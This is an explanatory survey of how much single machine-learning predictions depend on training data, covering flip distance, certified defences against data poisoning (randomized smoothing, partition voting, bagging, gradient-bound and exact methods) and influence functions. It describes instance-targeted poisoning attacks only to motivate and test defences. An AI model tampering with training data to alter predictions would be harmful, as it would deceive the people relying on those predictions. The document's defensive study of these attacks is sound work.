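# How far a single prediction depends on the training data: pointwise robustness, algorithmic stability and distributional robustness

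## What it means to change the training data behind one prediction

In machine learning, a single prediction is pointwise robust if it would have been the same had a few of the training examples been different. For example, a learning algorithm can use past loan applications to produce a model that sorts new ones into "approve" and "refuse". Each training example consists of a description of an applicant (the input) and the recorded answer (the label). A slightly different set of examples would have produced a slightly different model, which would have given some applicants the opposite answer.

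People care about how a prediction depends on its training data for different reasons. Some recorded labels are mistakes, and others are deliberately falsified. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, describe a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training set so that his own application is approved. Security researchers call this instance-targeted poisoning, which means changing the training data to alter the prediction on one input known in advance. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, suggest that someone who has been refused could contest the decision by pointing to the few training examples whose removal would reverse it. In one of their cases, a classifier wrongly marked a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training example (another review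 that also mentioned sex and drugs) would have reversed the prediction.

Statisticians and learning theorists had asked related questions long before. Algorithmic stability bounds how much a learning algorithm's output or loss changes when one training example changes. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) traces the first such results to the 1970s. Robust statistics deals with contamination, the corruption of part of the data before a model is fitted. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions around the training distribution, called the ambiguity set. These older traditions mostly give guarantees for a whole model or population.

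Proofs about single predictions are much more recent. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) introduced a method for decision trees, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) introduced linear classifiers that attach a guarantee to each prediction. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that only a few works certify anything against changes to the training data.

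### Training as a function of the data

Let S be the training dataset, x the input, and f(S, x) the answer for x after training on S. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) also defines a classifier as a function of both the training set and the input. Bousquet and Elisseeff instead use a learning algorithm A that maps S to a function A_S, which then maps x to an answer. The two notations are equivalent, since f(S, x) = A_S(x), but the first makes S an explicit argument.

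A prediction can change because the input x changes or because the training data S changes. If an applicant overstates her income, x changes, and the same model gives its answer for a different input. Attacks of this kind are called evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists them separately from poisoning. If somebody instead alters the bank's records and leaves the applicant's form as it was, S changes. The bank then has to train a new model on the altered dataset S′ and see what that model returns for the same applicant.

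Levine and Feizi explain that a guarantee against evasion is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the model's decision boundary, the line that separates one answer from the other. But changing the training set S moves that boundary, so Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, define robustness for the learning algorithm rather than for any one trained classifier.

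f must be a function, so the same training set and input must always give the same prediction. Neural networks usually start from random weights and are trained on examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can give different predictions for x. It then makes little sense to attribute a changed prediction to a changed dataset. To avoid this, Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed. Gao and colleagues treat the seed as a third argument of f. They also consider a weaker attacker who cannot foresee the seed, and for that attacker they ask how probable a wrong prediction is after retraining. The definitions that follow take the seed as fixed.

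### Four kinds of change, and a budget

A training-set perturbation is a permitted change to the training set S. The four basic kinds are deleting an example, inserting a new one, replacing an example with any other, and relabeling an example, which changes its recorded answer but not its description. Gao and colleagues define each formally.

The kind of change to allow depends on what might be wrong with the data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on relabelling because label errors are common, especially in data from outside sources, while tampering with the descriptions can be hard. Deletion suits a case described by Drews and colleagues, in which the data's owner suspects that ten examples came from an attacker but cannot tell which ten. If the prediction stays the same under every possible deletion of ten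 examples, it is also the prediction that the data would have given without the attacker's examples.

The budget is the largest number, or fraction, of examples that may change. Its meaning depends on how changes are counted. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions, so relabelling one example counts as two changes, a deletion of the old example and an insertion of the relabelled one. A budget of six in their unit therefore allows only three relabellings.

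### A tree with two leaves

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input to route it to one of several end points, called leaves. It then predicts from the labels of the training examples that reached the same leaf. Suppose a tree has 200 training examples and two leaves, with 100 examples in each. The first leaf holds 53 "approve" labels and 47 "refuse" labels, and the second holds 90 and 10. The tree predicts "approve" when at least half of the labels in the leaf are "approve", so both leaves currently give "approve". In this example, changing the data can change the labels in a leaf but not the tests that lead to it.

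In the first leaf, changing the prediction from "approve" to "refuse" takes four relabelled "approve" examples or seven deleted ones. Relabelling three leaves 50 against 50, and the prediction stays "approve" because exactly half is enough. Relabelling a fourth makes it 49 against 51, which changes the prediction. Deleting six instead leaves a tie at 47 against 47, and deleting a seventh changes the prediction by leaving 46 against 47.

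The second leaf works the same way with bigger numbers. Forty relabellings produce a tie at 50 to 50, and the 41st flips the answer. With deletions, it takes 80 to reach a tie at 10 to 10, and the 81st flips the answer.

| Leaf | "Approve" / "refuse" | Relabellings that flip it | Deletions that flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 / 47 | 4 (leaving 49 / 51) | 7 (leaving 46 / 47) |
| Second | 90 / 10 | 41 (leaving 49 / 51) | 81 (leaving 9 / 10) |

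Let g be the gap between the two counts, here 6 or 80. Deleting an "approve" example or inserting a "refuse" example closes the gap by one. Relabelling an "approve" example, or replacing it with a "refuse" example in the same leaf, closes the gap by two. The gap has to go below zero, so this takes g + 1 deletions or insertions, or g/2 + 1 relabellings or replacements (for even g).

Assuming fixed leaves is a fairly big simplification. Real tree-learning algorithms choose their questions from the data, so a couple of changed labels might send the applicant down a different route through the tree. Drews and colleagues chose to study trees partly because their structure is known to be unstable when the data changes. Their worked example has 13 training examples, coloured white or black, and one question that puts seven white and two black ones in the left leaf. They first had to check that this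 question stays among the best available whichever two examples are removed. They could then conclude that the white share of the leaf stays between 5/7 and 1, and that the answer stays white.

### Flip distance, and how to trap it between two numbers

The numbers 4, 7, 41 and 81 are flip distances. The flip distance of a prediction is the smallest number of permitted changes to the training data that can alter the prediction after retraining. Formally, it is the smallest b for which some dataset S′, reachable from S by at most b changes, has f(S′, x) ≠ f(S, x). If no such dataset exists, the flip distance is infinite.

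Flip distance measures the stability of a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Gao and colleagues tie their version to the true label, so a prediction that is already wrong scores zero. Hanneke and colleagues separate ordinary error from what they call prediction stability, which, like flip distance, doesn't depend on the true label. They point out that a useless rule that always outputs the same label is perfectly stable.

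A model's confidence is only a partial guide to the flip distance. The margin is how far a score or vote is from the point at which the prediction changes. In the first leaf, the "approve" share is 53%, three points above the threshold. A leaf ten times as large with the same share, 530 against 470, has the same margin in percentage points, but flipping its prediction takes 31 relabellings or 61 deletions. Converting a margin to a flip distance also requires knowing how far a single example can move the score, and outside toy trees that varies from example to example. Yang and colleagues found that the number of removals needed rises with the model's confidence, but also that a fairly small removal would overturn many confident predictions.

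For most models, nobody can compute the flip distance by trying every possible change to the training data. For the 13-example tree, checking all deletions of up to two examples means training 92 trees, and Drews and colleagues put the number for ten deletions out of 1,000 at about 10²³. This search is unnecessary for the two-leaf tree because all "approve" examples in a leaf are interchangeable, so only the counts matter. Gupta and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, deciding whether their version of the flip distance falls below a given threshold is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

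Researchers therefore bound the flip distance from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If someone finds six relabellings that flip the prediction for the first leaf, the flip distance is at most six, even if a better attack would need fewer. Many methods only estimate which examples to change, and the estimate can be wrong. Some of the sets that Yang and colleagues estimated did not flip the prediction when the model was retrained, so those sets give no upper bound. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) also uses retraining to check sets of changed labels.

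A pointwise certificate is a proof, issued with one prediction, that the prediction stays the same under every change within a budget. The number of changes it covers, called the certified radius, is always smaller than the flip distance and so gives a lower bound on it. For the first leaf, a proof that covers two relabellings is correct but loose, and the best possible proof covers three. Together, the loose proof and the clumsy attack would show that the flip distance is at least three and at most six.

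A failed attack is only weak evidence that a prediction is robust, because the attack may just be a bad one. Drews and colleagues say their method misses some robust predictions, so the lack of a proof is also only weak evidence that a prediction is fragile.

Papers define these numbers differently, so anyone comparing them should check the conventions first. Gupta and colleagues use "robustness" for the flip distance, and mention that other authors prefer the number one below it. They also count a flip as soon as *some* linear classifier fits the altered labels and gives the new answer. By that count, changing two labels out of thousands can turn a handwritten "0" into a "4", though a particular training routine run on the same altered data might still answer "0". *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues,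 2026) reserves "certified radius" for the largest safe number, which would be three for the first leaf, and uses "certificate" when only a lower bound on it is known. Gao and colleagues describe their certificate in words as a number of changes that leaves the prediction the same, but their formula requires only that an attacker needs *at least* that many to change it. The first leaf's certificate could therefore be as high as three under the description in words, or four under the formula. A difference of one hardly matters when the number is 41, but it matters for the first leaf because four relabellings are enough to flip the answer.

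### The choices that separate the definitions

The tree shows several of the choices behind a robustness definition. The test point matters, since changing an approval to a refusal takes four relabellings in the first leaf and 41 in the second. The dataset matters too, because another sample from the same population might have put 54 "approve" labels in the first leaf instead of 53, and the change would then take five relabellings. The distance also depends on the kind of change allowed, as the first leaf's prediction changes after four relabellings but only after seven deletions. Finally, the number of changes allowed matters. If only one example may change, neither leaf's prediction can change, so the two leaves count as equally robust.

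Definitions also differ in whether they consider the worst case or the average. Deleting seven well-chosen examples from the first leaf always flips its prediction, but deleting seven at random from that leaf flips it only if all seven are "approve" examples, which happens about once in a hundred tries. A definition can make this choice separately for the test point, the dataset and the change, and much confusion comes from using "worst case" without specifying which of these it applies to.

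Lastly, the notions differ in whether the model is retrained after the change. Unlike the others, DRO does not retrain it, because one model has to work for every distribution in the ambiguity set.

| | Pointwise robustness | Algorithmic stability | Robust statistics | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which test point | One given input | Every input, or a random one, depending on the version | None in particular; the result concerns fitted parameters or average error | None in particular; the result concerns expected loss |
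| Which dataset | The one in hand | Every possible dataset, or a random one | A random sample with a corrupt part | The one in hand, as a stand-in for its distribution |
| Which change | Deletion, insertion, replacement or relabelling | Removal or replacement | Contamination | A shift of the whole distribution |
| How many changes | Up to the budget | One | Up to a given fraction of the data | No count of examples; the ambiguity set has a size |
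| Worst case or average | Worst change, for one input and one dataset | Worst case throughout in the strict version; averages in weaker ones | Worst contamination, usually average over test points | Worst distribution, average within it |
| Does the model train again? | Yes, on each changed dataset | Yes, with one example gone or swapped | It trains once, on the contaminated data; the standard of comparison is the clean truth | No |
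| In plain words | Would this applicant get the same answer if a few records were different? | Does any one record make much difference to the method's losses? | Is the fit still good overall when part of the data is bad? | Which model does best on average in the worst population on the list? |

Uniform stability, the strict version of algorithmic stability, must hold for every training set, every changed example and every test point. It therefore covers more cases than a pointwise certificate for one applicant, but neither property implies the other. Hanneke and colleagues compare their prediction stability with the averaged kind of algorithmic stability and list two ways in which theirs is more demanding: the attacker may choose which examples to change after seeing the test input, and may change many of them. Only the second difference applies to uniform stability, which already allows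 for the worst choice of example but permits just one change. Uniform stability also limits only how much a loss can change, whereas a pointwise certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same.

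## Guaranteeing that one prediction survives any small change

A bank worried about tampered records could ask for a guarantee about its customers as a whole, such as that its model stays 97% accurate whichever few records someone alters. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that such a guarantee leaves the other 3% exposed and doesn't identify them. An attacker who wants one particular person to be denied a loan or parole needs only one error. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore want a certificate for each prediction, and they allow the attacker to choose a new set of changes for each person targeted.

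They also point out that guarantees about a population usually depend on assumptions about the data (say, that outliers have limited effects) and mean much less when those assumptions fail, while a pointwise certificate takes the training set as it is. Nor do they trust finding and removing bad labels beforehand, because a strong enough attacker can often get past such filters. A certificate covers every change within the budget, including changes designed to evade a filter. Since each certificate applies to one applicant, the bank also knows whose predictions it could not certify, and staff can review those.

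However, most of the methods that give useful results on neural networks require training the network differently. The certificate then applies to the new classifier, which may be less accurate than the one the bank would otherwise have used.

### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Randomised smoothing replaces one trained model with the majority vote of a great many, each trained on a slightly scrambled copy of the data. Researchers had already used it against evasion, where the noise goes into the input x. Rosenfeld and colleagues put the noise into the training labels instead. With two possible answers, the idealised procedure goes like this:

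1. Pick a noise rate q below one half.
2. Flip each training label with probability q, independently of the others, and train a model on the result.
3. Note that model's answer for x.
4. Repeat for every possible pattern of flips, and return the answer with the higher total probability. Call that probability p.

Now suppose an attacker relabels r examples before the random flips. Any scrambled copy that could come from the clean labels could also come from the tampered ones, only with a somewhat different probability. If the two distributions of scrambled copies overlap heavily, an answer that wins by a large margin under one can't lose under the other.

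To make this exact, Rosenfeld and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two sets of labels that differ in r places, it comes to r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q). A general theorem about smoothing guarantees the same winner as long as the divergence is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Putting the two together, the prediction stays the same whenever

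r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)].

With q = 0.4, a 90% majority certifies 6 relabellings and a 99.9% majority certifies 34. With q = 0.1, the same two majorities certify none and one. So for a given majority, more noise gives a larger radius. But models trained on noisier labels also agree with each other less, which lowers p, and the best noise rate has to be found by experiment. (A tighter calculation, which takes longer, certifies about twice as many relabellings for the same majority.)

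It is infeasible to train a model for every pattern of label flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using only linear classifiers, fitted by least squares to features that a neural network has already learned. The score for x is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Flipping labels at random therefore makes the score a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality gives a lower bound on p. Because this requires no sampling, the resulting certificate has no probability of failure.

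They report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier both gets right and certifies up to a given number of changes. Their most striking result is on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Against an undefended model, a fairly crude attack could flip the prediction for more than 99% of the test images by changing at most 23 training labels, chosen separately for each image. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 relabellings, which is 1.3% of the training set. Its certified accuracy fell below 50% only at over four times as many relabellings.

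Smoothing lowered accuracy even without an attack on MNIST 1/7, a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens. The smoothed classifier was right 94.5% of the time and the undefended model 99.1%, a large gap for such an easy task. High certified accuracy also isn't impressive by itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a useless rule that always returns the same label scores 50% on a balanced two-class test, however many training labels change.

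### Splitting the data so that each example reaches one model

Levine and Feizi use a much simpler argument to get a certificate that covers insertions and deletions as well as relabelling. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each, and returns the answer with the most votes.

A hash function (a fixed rule that turns an example into a number) decides which part each example goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. The result must depend only on the example itself. If the bank instead assigned records to the parts in turn, inserting one record at the start would move every later record to a different part and could change all k models.

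Suppose answer c wins with n_c votes, a rival answer c′ has n_c′ votes, and an attacker makes ρ insertions and deletions.

- Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one part, so at most ρ parts change.
- Training is deterministic, so a model whose part is the same as before casts the same vote as before. At most ρ votes change.
- At worst, all ρ of those votes move from c to c′. Then c keeps at least n_c − ρ votes and c′ has at most n_c′ + ρ, which means the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ρ.
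- The answer c therefore still wins if n_c − ρ ≥ n_c′ + ρ. If ties go to c′, it needs one vote more.

The certified radius is then ⌊(n_c − n_c′ − t)/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and t is 1 if a tie would go to c′ and 0 if it would go to c. If c has several rivals, the radius is the smallest value the formula gives across them.

Suppose 50 models split 31 to 19 in favour of approving a loan. The gap is 12 votes, so six insertions or deletions could at worst produce a 25–25 tie. The certificate covers all six if ties go to "approve", but only five if ties go to "refuse", because after five changes approval still wins by at least 26 votes to 24. A replacement counts as two changes, since it can affect two parts, so the certificate covers three replacements in the first case and two in the second.

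More parts make larger radii possible, since k models can certify at most k/2 changes, but each model is then trained on less data. The table shows the effect in Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object). The median radius is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%, and the training time is the time per model multiplied by the number of models, on one graphics processor.

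| Dataset | Parts | Median radius | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% | 5 hours |

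The vote stays surprisingly accurate on MNIST even when half of the individual answers are wrong, but not on CIFAR-10. There, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers accuracy by almost 15 points. It also lowers the median radius, because weaker models disagree more and the winning margin shrinks. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack, so there is no median radius to report.

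The radii are also small relative to the datasets. Nine changes are about 0.02% of CIFAR-10. A guarantee of that size would protect against a clerk who can get at a handful of files, but not against somebody who can upload thousands of images. The training time is less of an obstacle than it looks, since each model is small and the bank could train them all in parallel.

If the attacker can change only labels, the results are much better. Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA lets every model learn from all the training images without their labels, and divides only the labels into parts. Relabelling an example then affects only one part, so it counts as one change. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate and the median radius was 392 relabellings, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues. On MNIST, the median radius was 645, compared with fewer than 200. These guarantees assume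 that every image is genuine, since a single doctored image could affect all of the models.

In the most extreme test of the same idea, on MNIST 1/7, a clustering algorithm first sorted the images into two groups without using any labels. The labels were needed only to decide which group was the ones and which the sevens, and each of the 13,007 training labels counted as one vote. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified to stay the same if up to 5,952 labels, or 45.8% of the training set, were changed.

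### Random subsamples and overlapping parts

Bagging trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by voting. Statisticians value it for making learning more stable on average. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also yields pointwise certificates, because a few bad examples will be absent from most of the samples.

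Suppose each model trains on 100 examples drawn at random from 60,000, and 90% of such models give one answer and 10% the other. If an attacker replaces 305 examples, the chance that a model's sample contains at least one of them is just under 40%. Even if every model trained on a replaced example changed its answer, slightly more than half would still give the original one. The prediction is therefore certified to survive up to 305 replacements. Jia and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger number without knowing something about how the individual models learn.

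On MNIST, with 1,000 models trained on 100 examples each, they reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% when an attacker may modify, delete or insert 100 examples in any combination. They count a modification as one change, whereas Levine and Feizi count it as two. The guarantee is probabilistic, because 1,000 models give only an estimate of how models trained on all possible samples would vote. The certificates for the 10,000 test images are all correct with 99.9% confidence. If a service keeps answering new queries, the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows, so that figure doesn't hold indefinitely.

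Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, make this criticism and add that bagging had lower certified accuracy in practice. On CIFAR-10 with ten changes, they report certified accuracy of less than 40% for methods based on random samples and more than 46% for DPA. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, address part of the problem by choosing the samples with a hash function instead of at random, which controls how many models any one example can affect.

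Wang and colleagues' own method, Finite Aggregation, improves on DPA by letting the training sets overlap. It splits the data into k × d parts and trains k × d models, using each part to train d of them. With k = 50 and d = 32, this makes 1,600 models, each trained on one fiftieth of the data, as before. A changed example now reaches 32 of them, which is still 2% of the vote.

The gain comes from looking at how those 32 models vote. Some of them probably favour the runner-up already, so an attacker gets nothing by corrupting them. DPA has to assume that every change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Finite Aggregation instead calculates how much damage a change to each part could do, and assumes the attacker picks the most damaging parts.

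In the 31–19 example, if the models sharing any given part always split in that same ratio, 62% to 38%, one change could close the gap by at most 1 + 0.62 − 0.38 = 1.24 votes out of 50, where DPA assumes 2. The certificate would then cover nine changes instead of six. In practice, the split varies from part to part, and the certificate has to allow for the worst parts. On CIFAR-10, with the settings above, Wang and colleagues found that the radius grew for 38% of the test images, by an average of 1.18 changes.

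Certified accuracy for ten changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Across the three image datasets tested, the largest gains were between three and five percentage points. But Finite Aggregation needs 32 times as many models for this. At the speed Levine and Feizi reported, training them one after another would take about 40 hours instead of a little over one.

Cleverer voting may bring little further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, roughly, that if even the best learning method needs n clean examples to get an input right, then a training set of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n bad ones. If this is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that the individual models use the most data-efficient learning method available. That factor could be large,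 but the conjecture still suggests that the way to get larger radii is to use learning methods that need fewer examples. This fits the results on MNIST 1/7. It also fits Jia and colleagues' finding that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose significantly when they started from a network already trained on other images.

### Asking how easily each voter changes its mind

The results from 2020 to 2022 all treat the individual models as black boxes. DPA assumes that one bad example is always enough to change a model's prediction, though it might take dozens. Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop that assumption, and their April 2026 figures for relabelling are the best current ones.

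Their method, EnsembleCert, first works out how many relabellings it would take to switch each model to each other answer. It then finds the fewest relabellings that would overturn the vote. Suppose again that the vote splits 31–19, with ties going to the winner, and that each relabelling affects only one part. An attacker then has to switch seven models. If every model that voted "approve" needs three relabellings, the attacker needs 21, so the certificate covers 20 instead of 6. When the models need different numbers of relabellings, finding the smallest total is a version of the knapsack problem (here, choosing items that meet a target with the smallest total weight). Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that this version can be solved quickly.

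On CIFAR-10, the method certified up to 26.5% more relabellings with 10 models than with 1,000, taking the median over the test set. The old way of counting could never certify more than five relabellings with 10 models. This result considerably weakens the objection about the computation required, and suggests that much of the earlier splitting made up for missing information about the models.

A major limitation of the result is that ScaLabelCert, the second method Mohgaonkar and colleagues use to find how many relabellings each model needs, is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, a simpler model that predicts by comparing x with each training example. For real networks, which have finite width, the quality of the answer depends on the bound that can be found for each model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure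 Poisoning* adds that the method gives up some ordinary accuracy to handle large datasets. The figures also cover only relabelling. Against insertions and deletions, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still regard voting over separate parts of the training data as the state of the art.

### When the parts become too thin

Splitting the data works on images partly because image datasets contain so many examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* applies the method to graphs, where the items to classify are nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations. An attacker may change node labels, or add and remove links.

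The proof extends easily to graphs because it doesn't require the training examples to be independent, and linked nodes aren't. It only requires a limit on how many parts each suspect item can affect. If every label and every link goes to exactly one part, the formula for the radius is the same as for images.

The main problem is low accuracy. On Cora-ML, a common benchmark with seven classes, splitting the labels into 281 parts leaves an average of four labelled nodes in each. Even with 80 parts, the vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for one model trained on everything. Splitting the links causes a similar problem, because beyond about 50 parts hardly any nodes in a part are still connected.

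The proposed remedy fills in each part with guessed labels or links. To guess labels, the method first spreads the known ones to neighbouring nodes, then trains a model on the result and adds that model's most confident predictions as further labels. To guess links, it connects nodes that probably belong to the same class. Each part uses only its own suspect labels or links, so a bad one still affects only one model and the proof remains valid. Accuracy typically recovered to between 70% and 80%.

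Certificates against changed links need an extra check, because a model that ignores links is unaffected by any change in them. The experiments therefore count only results that beat such a model, and on Cora-ML plain splitting did not beat it even with no attack. The guesses also depend on linked nodes tending to belong to the same class, which isn't true of every graph. Predicting new links takes too much computation for the largest graphs, although the certificates for labels scale to them.

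*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) also extends these guarantees to text generation. It treats the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) as a classification with many possible answers, so that a vote over separately trained models can certify that choice.

### Certifying ordinary training

A bank may not want to replace its model with a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a given model and training procedure without changing them. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from some initial parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Changing the data changes these adjustments and so the final parameters. Abstract Gradient Training tracks a region containing every set of parameters that training could reach under any permitted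 change to the data.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w that starts at 0, and each training step adds the average "push" from ten examples, where a push is always between −1 and 1. On the clean data, the first average is 0.3. An attacker who replaces one of the ten examples can move the average by at most 0.2, so after one step w lies between 0.1 and 0.5. In the next step, the pushes from the nine unchanged examples are also ranges, because they depend on w, and the attacker's example adds further uncertainty. This calculation continues until training ends. If every w in the final range produces the same prediction for the applicant, that prediction has a certificate.

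For real networks, which have many parameters, the simplest version of the method keeps a separate interval for each one. This is fast, but it allows combinations of values that no actual dataset could produce. The error carries over from each step to the next, so the region can become far larger than necessary.

Sosnin and colleagues describe this trade-off with two terms from formal verification. A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some permitted change would flip, and complete if it certifies every prediction that no permitted change would flip. A method that is both gives a radius exactly one below the flip distance. Abstract Gradient Training and DPA are both sound but incomplete. DPA can miss the robustness of a model whose prediction would take several bad examples to change.

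Abstract Gradient Training's incompleteness matters because its bounds are often loose. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially when there are more than two classes, and that published tests of the method cover only small networks. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining it with voting over separate parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did this for networks of finite width, using the bounds to estimate how easily each vote changes.

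### Exact answers for small models

Researchers get exact answers by solving the problem with a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program for finding the best solution when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, such as a 1 or a 0 for whether the attacker changes a given example. Gupta and colleagues use one to compute their version of the flip distance, in which any linear classifier that fits the altered labels counts.

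The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so larger datasets are split into parts, each part is solved separately, and the results are added up. The total is a lower bound on the true number, because any classifier that gives x the new answer must disagree with at least the minimum number of labels in every part. The split only makes the calculation manageable, and no voting is involved.

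Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, go further and write equations for the training run itself, covering which examples the attacker changes, every step of gradient descent on the altered data, and the final model's predictions on the test inputs. The solver then searches for the changes that do the most damage.

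Any solution the solver finds is an actual attack, and any upper bound it proves on the possible damage is a sound certificate. When the damage from the best attack found equals the bound, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the certificate still holds but may overstate the possible damage.

The models for which this works are tiny. All of the experiments use a single linear layer, with a limit of one hour per problem:

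| Dataset | Training examples | Largest attack reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | 8 arbitrary replacements | Used to compare ways of speeding up the solver |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 50 labels, each shifted by a limited amount | Found the attack that most disrupts training |
| Halfmoons (artificial points in two classes) | 100 | 6 or more relabellings | Exact up to 5; sound but possibly loose beyond that |

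These experiments measure damage to a whole test set or to the training process. One could use the same equations to certify a single applicant's prediction by having the solver search for changes that flip it.

Existing incomplete methods, which are faster, could guarantee a test accuracy of only 0% in every setting tried. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those the methods had previously handled. That makes sense, since one bad example among 80 has far more influence on each training step than one among 50,000. On Halfmoons, then, the 0% is due more to the loose bounds than to the model.

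Both the exact method and Abstract Gradient Training assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of the training examples, so their certificates cover one particular training run and not a second run on the same records in a different order. In the exact method, a replacement must also take the same place in the same batch as the example it replaces. Bagging can work without a fixed seed, because Jia and colleagues include the randomness of training in what the vote averages over, but the resulting guarantee holds only with high confidence.

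## Estimating which training examples a prediction depends on

A bank already using a model, or an applicant it has refused, may prefer to measure how sensitive the model's prediction is to the training data rather than ask for a certificate. An analyst removes the training examples that seem to matter most to the prediction, retrains the model and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, the number of examples removed is an upper bound on the flip distance. The bank also gets a list of specific records to inspect, which a certificate doesn't provide.

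An unchanged answer proves nothing, because the analyst may have picked the wrong examples. Much of the research is about picking better ones.

### Leaving out one example at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out retraining. The analyst removes one training example, retrains on the rest, records how much the score for x changes, and repeats this for each example. With a fixed seed, this gives the exact effect of deleting each example on its own.

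Retraining without each example also takes as many training runs as there are examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained a small network on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds. At that speed, leaving out each of the 50,000 images in turn would still take about ten days on one graphics processor. Ordinary linear regression is an exception because a formula gives all the leave-one-out results from a single fit, as Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*.

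A bigger problem is that deleting a single example rarely flips a prediction. The first leaf of the two-leaf tree has 53 "approve" labels and 47 "refuse" labels, and deleting one "approve" label only lowers the "approve" share from 53% to 52.5%. Flipping the prediction takes seven such deletions, so the analyst needs a way to estimate the effect of deleting a group from the effects of single deletions.

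### The influence function

The influence function replaces retraining with a derivative. Give each training example a weight w_i, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the weighted total of the losses. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. At the minimum, the pulls of the examples on the parameters cancel out: Σ w_i g_i = 0, where g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i (the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and how fast).
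2. A small change in w_i upsets this balance, and θ has to move to restore it. Differentiating the equation gives g_i + H (dθ/dw_i) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the minimum.
3. So dθ/dw_i = −H⁻¹g_i. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, which moves the parameters by roughly +H⁻¹g_i.
4. If s is the model's score for the input x, and ∇s is the gradient of that score with respect to the parameters, removing example i changes the score by roughly ∇sᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

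An example therefore has a large effect on an applicant's score if it pushes the parameters strongly, the parameters move easily in that direction, and the score depends on the parameters that move. The analyst can invert H once and reuse the result for every training example and applicant.

The score in the leaf is the average of the labels. The formula gives the effect of removing one "approve" label as (1 − 0.53)/100, or 0.47 percentage points, compared with a true effect of 0.475 percentage points.

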